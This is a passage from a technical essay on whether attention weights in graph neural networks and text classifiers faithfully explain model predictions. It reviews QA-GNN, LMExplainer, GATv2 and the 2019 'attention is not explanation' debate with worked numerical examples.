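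They then removed "not" from the question. The context node's weight on *hair* became high, and the model picked *hair brush*. When they kept the negation but replaced "hair" with "art", the weight on *art* was low, and the model again picked *hair brush*. Both answers are correct. The text encoder trained without a graph picked *hair brush* for all three versions of the question.

This is better evidence than a single trace because the weights and the answer change together in a sensible way. But the edits changed the text encoder's output as well as the weights, so the weights might have reflected how the model handled the negation without causing the new answer. Changing only the weights, with the question held fixed, would test whether they affect the answer.

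The position of the concentrated weights also casts doubt on the obvious interpretation. A message that leaves the context node in the last layer changes the final vector of *hair* or *round brush*, but no later layer can carry that information back to the context node. Except for the weight on the context node's message to itself, these weights can affect the answer only through the pooled vector. The low weight on *hair* in the last layer therefore doesn't mean that the context node ignored what *hair* sent it.

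QA-GNN fails on a double negative in another set of questions. When asked what you may become if you have to read a very dry book, it correctly chooses *bored* over *interested*. It also correctly switches to *interested* if the book is "not dry" or if the question asks what you may "not become". When the question contains both negations, the answer should be *bored* again, but QA-GNN still chooses *interested*. The four answers fit a crude rule that picks *interested* whenever the question contains "not". The text encoder alone answers *bored* every time, so it gets the double negative right without responding to either negation.

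In 2021, Yasunaga and colleagues measured accuracy on all the test questions that contained negation words. The text encoder alone scored 54.2%, MHGRN 54.8% and QA-GNN 58.8%. Without the edges between the context node and the rest of the graph, QA-GNN scored 55.1%. These scores support the claim that connecting the question to the graph helped with negation, but they don't validate the traces or the pattern of weights for the round brush, which are selected examples. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report how often a trace ends at the model's answer, or whether traces for wrong answers look different.

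### Handing the heavy nodes to a language model

A list of nodes and edges can be hard to read, so some developers have a language model turn it into prose. *LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system based on QA-GNN's design. The system prunes the graph to 200 nodes, runs a five-layer graph attention network, and ranks the nodes by attention in the last layer. It then sends the top nodes to a GPT model with the question, the choices and the predicted answer. GPT writes one passage on why the question-answering model chose its answer and another on why it rejected the alternatives.

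Attention weights belong to edges, so ranking nodes by attention discards information about which connections had high weights. The published examples list node names without the relations between them, so GPT has to supply those relations itself. GPT is also told to explain why each listed element supports the predicted answer, which assumes that each one does.

In one example, the question is what parents tell a child to do on the weekend, and the model wrongly predicts *clean room*. The five top-ranked elements are "Place Baseball", "Asleep", "Subway", "Ups" and "Mentors". GPT's explanation connects baseball with activities that require tidying up, the subway with daily routines, and "ups" with picking things up. The explanation is fluent, but hardly anyone would have guessed *clean room* from those five elements. A reader who saw only the explanation could easily miss how weak the evidence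 was.

Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for 20 randomly selected questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts in language processing gave the explanations 0.91 for overall quality and 0.95 for trustworthiness, and fifty crowdworkers gave them 0.85 and 0.86. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed to people, not how faithful they were to the way the model made its decisions.

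GPT-4 also rated the explanations for faithfulness, comparing each one with the reasoning of an imagined language model that is always right. A threshold of 3 out of 5 always separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. This suggests that the score reflects whether the answer was right, although Chen and colleagues present the result as a success. A faithful explanation of a mistake should also score well. GPT-4 gave the *clean room* explanation 1 out of 5 for faithfulness because it attributed abstract thought to a statistical process, but that objection would apply equally to the explanations of correct answers.

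When Chen and colleagues removed the interpreting component, which contains the graph attention, accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test questions fell from 77.3% to 72.0%, so the component as a whole was useful, at least with the older text encoder RoBERTa-large. With Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, test accuracy was 77.4% with the graph and 78.2% without it. Neither comparison tests whether the top-ranked nodes were the ones that mattered. A direct test would have been to remove those nodes and run the model again.

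### Genes, stocks and business processes

The same practice appears in fields where users cannot easily judge an edge from everyday knowledge. In genetics, *Incorporating Contextual Information into KGWAS for Interpretable GWAS Discovery* (2026) presents a model that predicts how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a trait. Its original graph has 12.1 million edges connecting variants, genes and groups of genes with shared functions. After training, the researchers extract small subgraphs, which they call disease-critical networks, meant to show how a variant affects the trait.

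The method uses attention scores from before the softmax, because the weights after it also depend on how many edges compete. It normalises the scores within each edge type and, if several types of edge join the same two nodes, keeps the highest score. For each variant it selects the k genes with the highest scores, then k more for each of those genes. This rule returns k genes even for a variant with no good candidates, and keeping only the highest score means that a single edge type can determine how a pair ranks.

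The researchers assume that a score reflects how much its edge contributes to the prediction. Their experiments tested whole groups of edges. They reduced the graph to 625,000 edges by dropping less specific edge types, restricting the genes, and replacing the links between genes with links derived from laboratory experiments. With data from 10,000 people, the model then recovered 79.7 of a possible 300 known genetic locations for three blood traits, up from 62.3. Randomising the links between genes in the reduced graph lowered the number to 67.3, so these links carried useful information, but the comparison doesn't identify which of them did.

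In another of their experiments, removing all links between genes from the original graph substantially worsened a two-layer model, but a three-layer model without those links performed as well as models that had them. The researchers think the extra layer let information travel between genes by other routes. An edge can therefore matter a great deal in one model and be replaceable in another that makes equally good predictions.

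To evaluate the extracted networks, the researchers compared an example variant across three training runs and found that the edges were more consistent with the smaller graph. They acknowledge that a sparser graph would produce some of this consistency anyway. They also found published links between some of the selected genes and processes in leukaemia, the disease the experimental cells came from. These links make the network biologically plausible, but a model could select well-known genes without relying on the displayed edges.

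In *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network*, Fanshawe, Masih and Cameron (2025) predict how closely pairs of S&P 500 stocks will move together over the next ten days. They average each edge's attention weights over the heads and treat the average as one stock's relative influence on another. To study sectors, they add up the weights on all edges from one sector to another. A sector with three times as many neighbouring stocks would therefore get three times the total even if every weight were equal.

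Fanshawe and colleagues' forecasts had an average error of 0.230, compared with 0.307 for simply reusing past correlations, and their trading strategy outperformed the stock index. Both results evaluate the whole model rather than the attention weights alone, and part of every forecast bypasses attention because the model adds its graph-based correction to the historical correlation. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that removing a neighbour with a high weight may not materially change a prediction, but they interpret the weights as influence without testing what happens when such neighbours are removed.

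Instead, they compare the weights with economic expectations. Energy stocks' weight on their own sector rose from 0.05 to 0.35 during the COVID-19 crisis, which they link to the collapse in oil demand. During the war in Ukraine, financial stocks' weights shifted towards health care and consumer goods, which they call counterintuitive and then explain through inflation. Real estate stocks' weights on health care were persistently large, and they could find no convincing economic reason for this. This kind of comparison can hardly count against the weights, because expected patterns are taken as confirmation and most unexpected ones can be explained as indirect effects.

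*Time-Aware and Transition-Semantic Graph Neural Networks for Interpretable Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (Wang and Damiani, 2025) predicts the next event in processes such as handling a support request. Its graph is a chain in which each event connects to the next. Wang and Damiani point out that each node has only one neighbour, so the normalised attention weight is always 1. In this form of the model, the weights therefore cannot show which connections matter more than others.

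They don't discuss a further consequence of this. The time between events and the type of transition enter those equations only through the attention weight, so if the weight is always 1, neither can affect the prediction. Yet adding transition types raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points on all five datasets. Perhaps the software also connected each event to itself, so that the softmax divided the weight between two edges, or perhaps the gains came from chance differences between training runs.

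Other versions of the model multiply the attention score by a factor that shrinks with an event's age. Heat maps of the result show high importance for recent events, and Wang and Damiani take this as confirmation that the model focuses on them. The decay factor creates part of that pattern, but probably not all of it, since even the oldest event in the heat maps keeps about 74% of its score. Because the maps show the combined value, readers can't tell how much of the pattern the model learned.

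They also report a correlation of 0.74 between the attention weights and the scores for transition types, and conclude that transition types meaningfully influence attention. But their formula computes each weight by adding a node term to the transition score and multiplying the sum by the decay factor. Ignoring the decay, if the two terms were independent and varied equally, their sum would have a correlation of about 0.71 with either one. The formula alone would therefore produce a correlation close to 0.74, whether or not transition types affected the predicted event.

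## Does the edge with the largest weight contribute most?

The edge with the largest weight does not necessarily contribute most. Each edge adds its attention weight multiplied by its message, and messages differ in length and in whether they raise or lower an answer's score. It follows from the equations alone that the edge with the largest weight may contribute little, or even lower the score of the answer the model gives.

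### A heavy edge that lowers the score

Take a network with one attention layer and a linear read-out, which means that an answer choice's score is the dot product of one node's final vector with a learned vector $w$. If the final vector is the weighted sum of the incoming messages, the score splits into one term per edge:

$$S = w^{\top} \sum_j \alpha_j m_j = \sum_j \alpha_j c_j, \qquad c_j = w^{\top} m_j$$

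The number $c_j$ is the effect of message $j$ per unit of weight, and $\alpha_j c_j$ is the edge's contribution. Suppose that two edges lead into *office building*:

| Edge | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |

The score is 0.2. If every other choice scores lower, the model answers "office building". A lowered the score of this answer, and the model chose it because B raised the score by more. An interface that shows the heaviest edge still presents A as the reason.

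Attention weights cannot show whether an edge raises or lowers the answer's score, because the softmax never produces a negative number. The direction of the effect depends on the message and the read-out. QA-GNN computes the key and the message with separate learned maps, so nothing in the architecture ensures that an edge with a high attention score also has a message that raises the answer's score.

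Contributions also have a weakness, because they measure each message against zero. If the incoming weights add up to 1, adding the same vector to every message adds that vector to the sum, and a constant later in the network can subtract it, so the output stays the same for every input. Suppose this changes the two effects to +1 and +5 and the read-out subtracts 2. The score is still 0.7 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.2, but A's contribution is now +0.7. Comparing each effect with the weighted average avoids the problem. A's effect is 1.2 below the average both before and after the change, so A pulls the score down in both cases.

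Deleting an edge from such a network makes this comparison automatically, because the softmax gives the deleted edge's weight to the remaining edges. Without A, edge B has a weight of 1 and the score rises from 0.2 to 3. Without B, the score falls to −1. Deleting A changes the score by 2.8, four times the size of A's original contribution.

Ordinary training partly aligns weights with effects. A small increase in edge $j$'s attention score changes the answer's score at a rate of $\alpha_j (c_j - S)$, which is positive only if the edge's effect is above average. When "office building" is the correct choice, training therefore tends to shift weight from A to B. But when it is a wrong choice, training reduces its score by shifting weight towards edges that lower it. The network also uses the same parameters for every question, so it can't adjust one edge's weight in isolation. The algebra shows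 that weight and contribution can disagree, but not how often they do in a trained model.

### Long and short messages

Even if every message raises the score, a large weight on a short message may contribute less than a small weight on a long one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined this in BERT, a language model whose attention also adds up vectors multiplied by weights. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts and compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplied. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths within an attention head was 22% of their mean. In the head where the lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

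The clearest case was the marker that separates two passages in BERT's input. Earlier researchers had found that this marker received very large weights, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the products of weight and vector were small. They think BERT puts weight on the marker when there is no useful information for a head to collect.

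Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight. Someone who looked only at the weights would have missed how BERT reduces the influence of common words.

*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) corrects attention weights by multiplying each one by the length of the vector it scales. The same correction would work in QA-GNN, where each weight would be multiplied by the length of its message. Generic nodes such as *place* might send short messages, just as common words have short vectors in BERT, but that would need measuring.

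A message's length still doesn't show its direction. If the messages in the two-edge example were single numbers and the read-out left them unchanged, the corrected values would be 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B. These values rank the edges correctly but don't show that A lowered the score. Two long messages that point in opposite directions can also cancel out.

### What else reaches the node

Weights also depend on how many edges compete for them. *GraphToolbox* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this in a model that forecasts electricity demand in 12 French regions. It multiplies each weight by the number of competing edges and subtracts 1, so that an even share becomes 0. A weight of 0.4 becomes −0.2 when two edges compete, and a weight of 0.1 becomes +4 when fifty do. In QA-GNN, the multiplier would be the number of outgoing edges from the source node. The adjustment makes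 the weights comparable, but it does not account for the messages the edges carry.

Some information doesn't travel along any edge of the knowledge graph. In QA-GNN, a node's final vector is its starting vector plus five updates. An edge could have 90% of the weight in an update and still contribute little, if that update is tiny compared with the vector it is added to. Each node also sends a message to itself, which takes a share of the attention weight but doesn't correspond to any fact in the graph.

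A node's own information can matter far more than its neighbours' information. Campagne and colleagues replaced one region's inputs with their average over the test year and measured how much the forecasts changed. Replacing a region's own inputs changed its forecast by 662 megawatts on average, while replacing a neighbouring region's inputs changed it by 27 to 146 megawatts. Even the heaviest edge from a neighbour may therefore explain only a small part of such a forecast.

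QA-GNN's read-out is also nonlinear. Yasunaga and colleagues pass each weighted sum through a two-layer network and compute the final score with another network, so an edge's effect depends on which other messages arrive. Suppose two edges each add 1 to a quantity $x$ that starts at 0, and the next step outputs $\max(0, x - 1)$. Removing either edge reduces the output from 1 to 0. The two effects therefore add up to twice the output, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between the edges.

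### Several weights for one edge

Each head has its own learned transformation, so an edge carries a different message in each head. Averaging the edge's weights over the heads can hide large differences between heads.

Suppose that edge A has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in two heads, while edge B has 0.1 and 0.9. Both edges have an average weight of 0.5. If messages in the first head raise the score by 0.2 per unit of weight and messages in the second raise it by 4, A contributes 0.58 and B contributes 3.62. B contributes about six times as much as A, even though their average weights are equal.

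QA-GNN's published equations use one attention head, so each edge has five weights, one per layer. Which of these weights matter depends on the route the information takes. The route from the context node through *elevator* and *building* to *office building* crosses three edges. Information can stay at a node during the other two layers, so there are ten possible timings. The step from *elevator* to *building* can happen only in layer 2, 3 or 4, so that edge's weights in layers 1 and 5 do not affect this route.

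### Messages that carry other nodes' information

From the second layer on, a message from *basement* also contains some of the information *basement* received in earlier layers. If edges run in both directions, information about *elevator* can reach the context node in the first layer, *basement* in the second and *building* in the third. A third-layer edge from *basement* to *building* with a large weight may therefore carry information about *elevator*, although a user would take it to be about basements.

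This effect can be large. Suppose, for simplicity, that each message is a copy of the sender's vector, and that in the first layer *building* takes 80% of its new vector from *elevator* and 20% from its own old vector. If the edge from *building* to *office building* has a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, 0.48 of that comes from *elevator* and only 0.12 from *building* itself. Methods that combine layers multiply weights along routes in this way, but the products leave out how each layer transforms the messages.

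By QA-GNN's fifth layer, a message can contain information from any node within four edges of its sender. If edges run in both directions, that covers the whole subgraph. Every retrieved node is a mentioned entity or a neighbour of one, and every mentioned entity is directly connected to the context node, so no two nodes are more than four edges apart. The sending node's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate what its message contains.

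### One ranking for every receiver

In the original graph attention network, senders rank in the same order for every receiver, so a weight reveals less about an individual edge than it seems to. The reason is the form of the attention score:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(u_i + v_j)$$

where $u_i$ is a single number computed from the receiving node and $v_j$ is a single number computed from the sending node. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_k$, then $u_i + v_j$ is greater than $u_i + v_k$ whatever the value of $u_i$. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve this order. Sender $j$ therefore gets more weight than sender $k$ at every node that receives messages from both.

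Brody, Alon and Yahav proved this result in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) and called such attention static. If *elevator* gets more weight than *salt water* at *building*, it must also get more weight at *sea*, provided that both nodes send messages to both receivers. Attention is dynamic if it can learn to give any sender the largest weight at any receiver.

With static attention, the receiver affects only how evenly the weights are spread. For example, if two senders have $v$ equal to 2 and −1, a receiver with $u = 3$ has sums of 5 and 2, which give weights of 0.95 and 0.05. A receiver with $u = -3$ has sums of −1 and −4, which LeakyReLU shrinks to −0.2 and −0.8, giving weights of 0.65 and 0.35. If all the sums at a node are positive, $u_i$ adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax. Receivers with the same neighbours then have identical weights,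 as Campagne and colleagues measured in a trained network.

An edge in such a network may therefore have a large weight only because its sender ranks highly for every receiver. The ranking depends only on the senders, even though the display shows a connection between two nodes. Some versions of the network add a term for the relation to the score, which lets the ranking differ between receivers, but only because of the relations on their edges.

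The ranking is fixed only within one head and one layer, for one set of node vectors. Eight heads can have eight different rankings, and a different question can change the node vectors and therefore the ranking.

Brody and colleagues built a small task to show what the limitation prevents. Each graph has two groups of nodes, and every node in the first group connects to every node in the second. Nodes in the first group have a letter and a number, and nodes in the second have only a letter. The network has to give each node in the second group the number that goes with its letter, so each of these nodes needs to attend to a different node in the first group. A graph attention network with one head couldn't fit even the training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

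### How GATv2 avoids the fixed ranking

In the original score, the matrix multiplication and the dot product are both linear, so they collapse into one step, and only a single number per node reaches the LeakyReLU. GATv2, the replacement that Brody and colleagues propose, applies the LeakyReLU before the dot product:

$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

The operator $\|$ joins the two node vectors end to end. LeakyReLU now acts separately on each coordinate of a vector, so the receiver can change which sender scores highest.

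Suppose each node's vector is a single number, +1 or −1, and nodes should attend to senders with the same number. Let $W$ produce the two coordinates $h_i + h_j$ and $-(h_i + h_j)$, and let $a$ add them up. If the numbers match, the coordinates are 2 and −2 in some order. LeakyReLU turns these into 2 and −0.4, which add up to a score of 1.6. If the numbers differ, the score is 0. The matching sender therefore scores higher for both +1 and −1 receivers, which the original score can't achieve.

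Brody and colleagues proved that GATv2 can represent any such assignment of senders to receivers, given enough coordinates. GATv2 solved the letter-and-number task perfectly with one head, even with 100 nodes in each group. When the researchers added random false edges to two standard datasets, accuracy fell for both networks, but less for GATv2. The researchers suggest that the original network can't distinguish false edges from real ones because it scores the two ends separately. If so, a false edge from a high-ranking sender would get a large weight and could appear in an explanation.

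GATv2's advantage over the original network on ordinary benchmarks in 2021 was often small. On one node-classification dataset, the best accuracy was 71.9% for GATv2 and 71.6% for the original. GraphSAGE, which gives all neighbours equal weight, beat both on two link-prediction datasets. Brody and colleagues note that in some tasks the same nodes may be influential for every receiver, in which case a fixed ranking is enough.

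GATv2 can also learn a nearly fixed ranking. Campagne and colleagues found that the sender alone explained 94% of the variation in the adjusted weights in one of the French electricity models that used GATv2. So GATv2's weights don't necessarily describe individual connections.

### Does QA-GNN have this limit?

QA-GNN does not have the fixed ranking, because it multiplies the query and the key instead of adding one number from each node. Its softmax compares the targets of one source, so a fixed ranking would force all sources to rank the same targets in the same order. But if two targets have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), a source with query (1, 0) scores the first target higher, while a source with query (0, 1) scores the second higher.

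Dot-product attention has a milder limit. If one key lies on a straight line between two others, its score is always between theirs, so it can never be the highest. Brody and colleagues proved that dot-product attention is fully dynamic when the node vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. They don't expect the limit to cause harm in practice, because each node has only a few neighbours to attend to. Like GATv2, QA-GNN could still learn similar queries for all its sources, and it would then rank targets in much the same order for every source.

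### When weight and contribution agree

The ranking of edges by weight matches their ranking by contribution under fairly strict conditions. This happens if the network has one attention layer with one head and a linear read-out, all the edges being compared enter the node used by the read-out, and their messages raise the score and have similar lengths and directions. The effects $c_j$ are then roughly equal, so the contributions are roughly proportional to the weights.

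Messages can differ somewhat without changing which edge contributes most. An edge with a weight of 0.7 contributes more than an edge with a weight of 0.3 unless the second edge's message has at least 2.3 times the effect of the first's. In BERT, vector lengths one standard deviation above and below the mean differ by a factor of about 1.6, so ordinary variation in length would not reverse the order of two edges with these weights, although a difference in direction still could.

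QA-GNN has five layers and a non-linear read-out, so it meets few of these conditions. Its heaviest edges may still contribute most, but the weights alone are not enough to show this.

Even when all the conditions hold, an edge can contribute a lot to the score without the score depending on it. If the incoming weights add up to 1 and all the messages are identical, an edge with a weight of 0.7 supplies 70% of the score, but deleting it changes nothing because the softmax redistributes its weight to other edges with the same message. If this simplified network normalised by source, as QA-GNN does, the target's other messages would gain no weight, so the score would fall in proportion to the deleted edge's weight.

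## What did the dispute over attention in text models establish?

The dispute established that attention weights often rank inputs poorly by their importance to a text model's output. It did not establish that the weights have no effect, and researchers still disagree about whether they count as explanations. The main experiments, from 2019, measured how often weights fail to match importance in trained models, which cannot be determined from equations alone.

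### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models with a single attention layer. An encoder turns each word into a vector, the attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer computes the prediction from that average. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about other words. For comparison, they also used a convolutional encoder and an "average" encoder, which processes each word separately.

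"Attention is not Explanation" examines attention models trained on seven two-way classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, it compares the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed.

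They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the tasks, the mean τ between weights and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 with the BiLSTM and from 0.50 to 0.79 with the average encoder. On IMDB film reviews, it was about 0.44 with the BiLSTM and 0.67 with the average encoder, so weights and gradients put roughly 72% and 84% of word pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

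Part of this difference follows from how the two encoders work. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients. If $x_t$ is the input word at position $t$, $h_s$ the encoder's vector at position $s$, and $w$ a linear read-out, the gradient of the score is:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\, w^{\top} \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

With the average encoder, only the term $s = t$ remains, so the word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor, which guarantees some agreement between the two. With a BiLSTM, the word also affects the output through the vectors at other positions, each with its own weight. Because the weights rank positions while the gradients rank words, the two rankings can disagree even if the weights describe the attention layer perfectly.

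A low correlation between attention weights and another measure of importance doesn't show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, and they acknowledged that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. But gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other more strongly than either did with the BiLSTM's attention weights, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

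### Different weights with the same prediction

In another experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

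For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. The clearest exception was hospital summaries that the model classified as diabetic, where changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are nearly enough to determine the diagnosis.

In their first draft, Jain and Wallace wrote that the words "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. They dropped that sentence from the published version and made the weaker claim that the original weights are not a unique explanation. They also conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

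The weaker claim is right, but it doesn't show that the actual weights had no effect on the score. Suppose three words have effects of 4, 2 and 0 per unit of weight. Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 give a score of 2, as do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The original weights still matter, because moving 0.2 of the weight from the last word to the first would raise the score to 2.8.

In almost any model that reduces many weights to one number, different weights can produce the same score. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words, each with its own weight. The weights must add up to 1, and fixing the score adds a second constraint, which leaves 177 directions in which they could vary. Alternatives are scarce only when the score is near the highest or lowest that any weights could produce, which might happen when one decisive word has most of the weight.

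*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the result by noting that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights. That would be a serious problem for someone trying to infer the weights from the output, but a developer can read them from the network and needs to know how they affected the output.

Shuffling provides better evidence on that question than the search does. In the three-word example, two of the three arrangements of the weights would change the score by 0.7, so shuffling would show that the weights matter. If nearly every arrangement leaves a prediction unchanged, as in the film review, the particular weights probably made little difference to it.

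### How many items had to be erased

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided the mismatch between words and positions by testing only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

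Erasing the item with the largest attention weight usually had more effect than erasing a random item, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. But in models that attended to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases, even though there were typically ten or fewer sentences.

Serrano and Smith then erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. Ranking by attention weight often took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradient usually took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

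The gradient here measures how the probability of the predicted class changes as the attention weight on an item increases. Unlike an attention weight, the gradient can be negative, so items that oppose the decision rank last. Erasing those items would raise that probability.

When models attended to individual words, changing the decision often required erasing a large share of several hundred words, far more than the few with large weights. Serrano and Smith conclude that the items with large weights were often not the real reason for the decision. They recognise that redundancy could also explain some of this, since several sentences may each show that a question is about sport. The comparison with gradients is more convincing because redundancy increases the number of items that must be erased under either ranking.

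### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without finding a model that would produce them. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks with an LSTM, the same kind of recurrent encoder.

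The table gives the accuracy results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the "simple model" processes each word without its context.

| Model | Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
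| LSTM | uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model | uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model | from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model | from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, its F1 score was less than 0.01 below that of the model with learned weights, so they excluded those datasets as unsuitable for the debate. The test shows whether a task needs learned weights, but not whether a model that has them relies on them, because a network trained with uniform weights may have found another way to solve the task. Even a large drop in F1 wouldn't show that the individual weights rank words correctly.

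Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on SST but varied widely on diabetes summaries with a negative label, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. The test gives a baseline for how much weights normally vary, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because two models could make the same prediction for different reasons and each have weights that describe its own computation.

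Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the LSTM's weights to the simple model and kept them fixed during training. On all four datasets, the simple model did better with these weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter for the task, and are unlikely to be arbitrary. But the LSTM computed them after reading the whole text, so they could also carry some information about context. And the words that are useful for the task may not be the ones that drove the LSTM's own prediction.

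**A whole adversarial model.** To meet their own objection, they trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. Its loss for each text was:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the base model. TVD measures the distance between their predictions, and KL measures the difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention weights different. One set of parameters now had to work for every text.

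Training a model to produce alternative weights was harder than choosing them text by text, but it worked. On IMDB, one adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 with weights at an average distance of 0.615 from the base model's, on a measure that cannot exceed about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such results should worry anyone looking for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. The results support Jain and Wallace's claim more strongly than their own search did, because a trained model produced the alternative weights.

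The adversary's weights helped the simple model much less than the original weights did, except on the anaemia dataset, where the two sets of weights were also more alike. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily replace. The result shows that the adversary's weights are poor indicators of which words are informative, but they may still accurately describe how the adversary makes its decisions, because its encoder could have moved the useful information to the positions with large weights.

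### Where the dispute stands

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes it as still contested whether attention weights are evidence of how a model works. It notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers. Its own experiments instead redirect attention inside language models to see whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also describes a move towards causal tests, with pictures of attention used to form hypotheses.

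Recent work offers evidence for both sides. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses activation patching to examine a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. This technique replaces an internal vector and measures the effect on the output. Patching position 31 had the largest effect, although that position received almost no attention. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention, but only 13 was among the ten positions with the largest effects. However, the weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions were important as a group.

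*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position and presents heavily weighted sentences from a court case as a partial explanation. It checks the explanation by removing those sentences and observing how the predictions change, so even this defence of attention relies on an intervention.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, Wiegreffe and Pinter don't see it as a problem that very different weights could have produced the same prediction. They agree that this matters if an explanation has to identify what was responsible for the output.

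### What carries over to graphs

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that graph researchers had no comparable debate and at best averaged each edge's weights over the layers. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) review the text experiments before using attention in their own graph network, and conclude that the question is still open.

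The finding about encoders probably applies best to graphs. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, so that each vector contained only its own word, it took far fewer erasures to change the decision, and attention weights generally ranked items at least as well as gradients did. Among models that attended to words, those with convolutional encoders, which mix in only nearby words, also needed fewer erasures than those with recurrent encoders. The first layer of a graph network resembles the models without an encoder because its nodes have not yet exchanged messages, while later layers resemble the recurrent models. If the pattern holds, weights in later layers should be worse guides to the original facts, but the text experiments can't confirm this for graphs.

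The argument from alternative weights also applies to graph models, with the same weakness. QA-GNN computes one score per answer choice from five layers of weights, so very different weights could easily produce the same score. Testing this would be more complicated than in text models, because changing the weights in the first layer changes the node vectors and therefore the attention scores in every later layer. Jain and Wallace could hold the encoder's vectors fixed because their models had only one attention layer.

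An edge suppression test on a graph is easier to interpret than a word deletion test on text. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything in the training data, whereas deleting an edge removes one fact and leaves a valid graph. Deleting an edge also applies to every layer, while Serrano and Smith erased an item only at the final attention layer.

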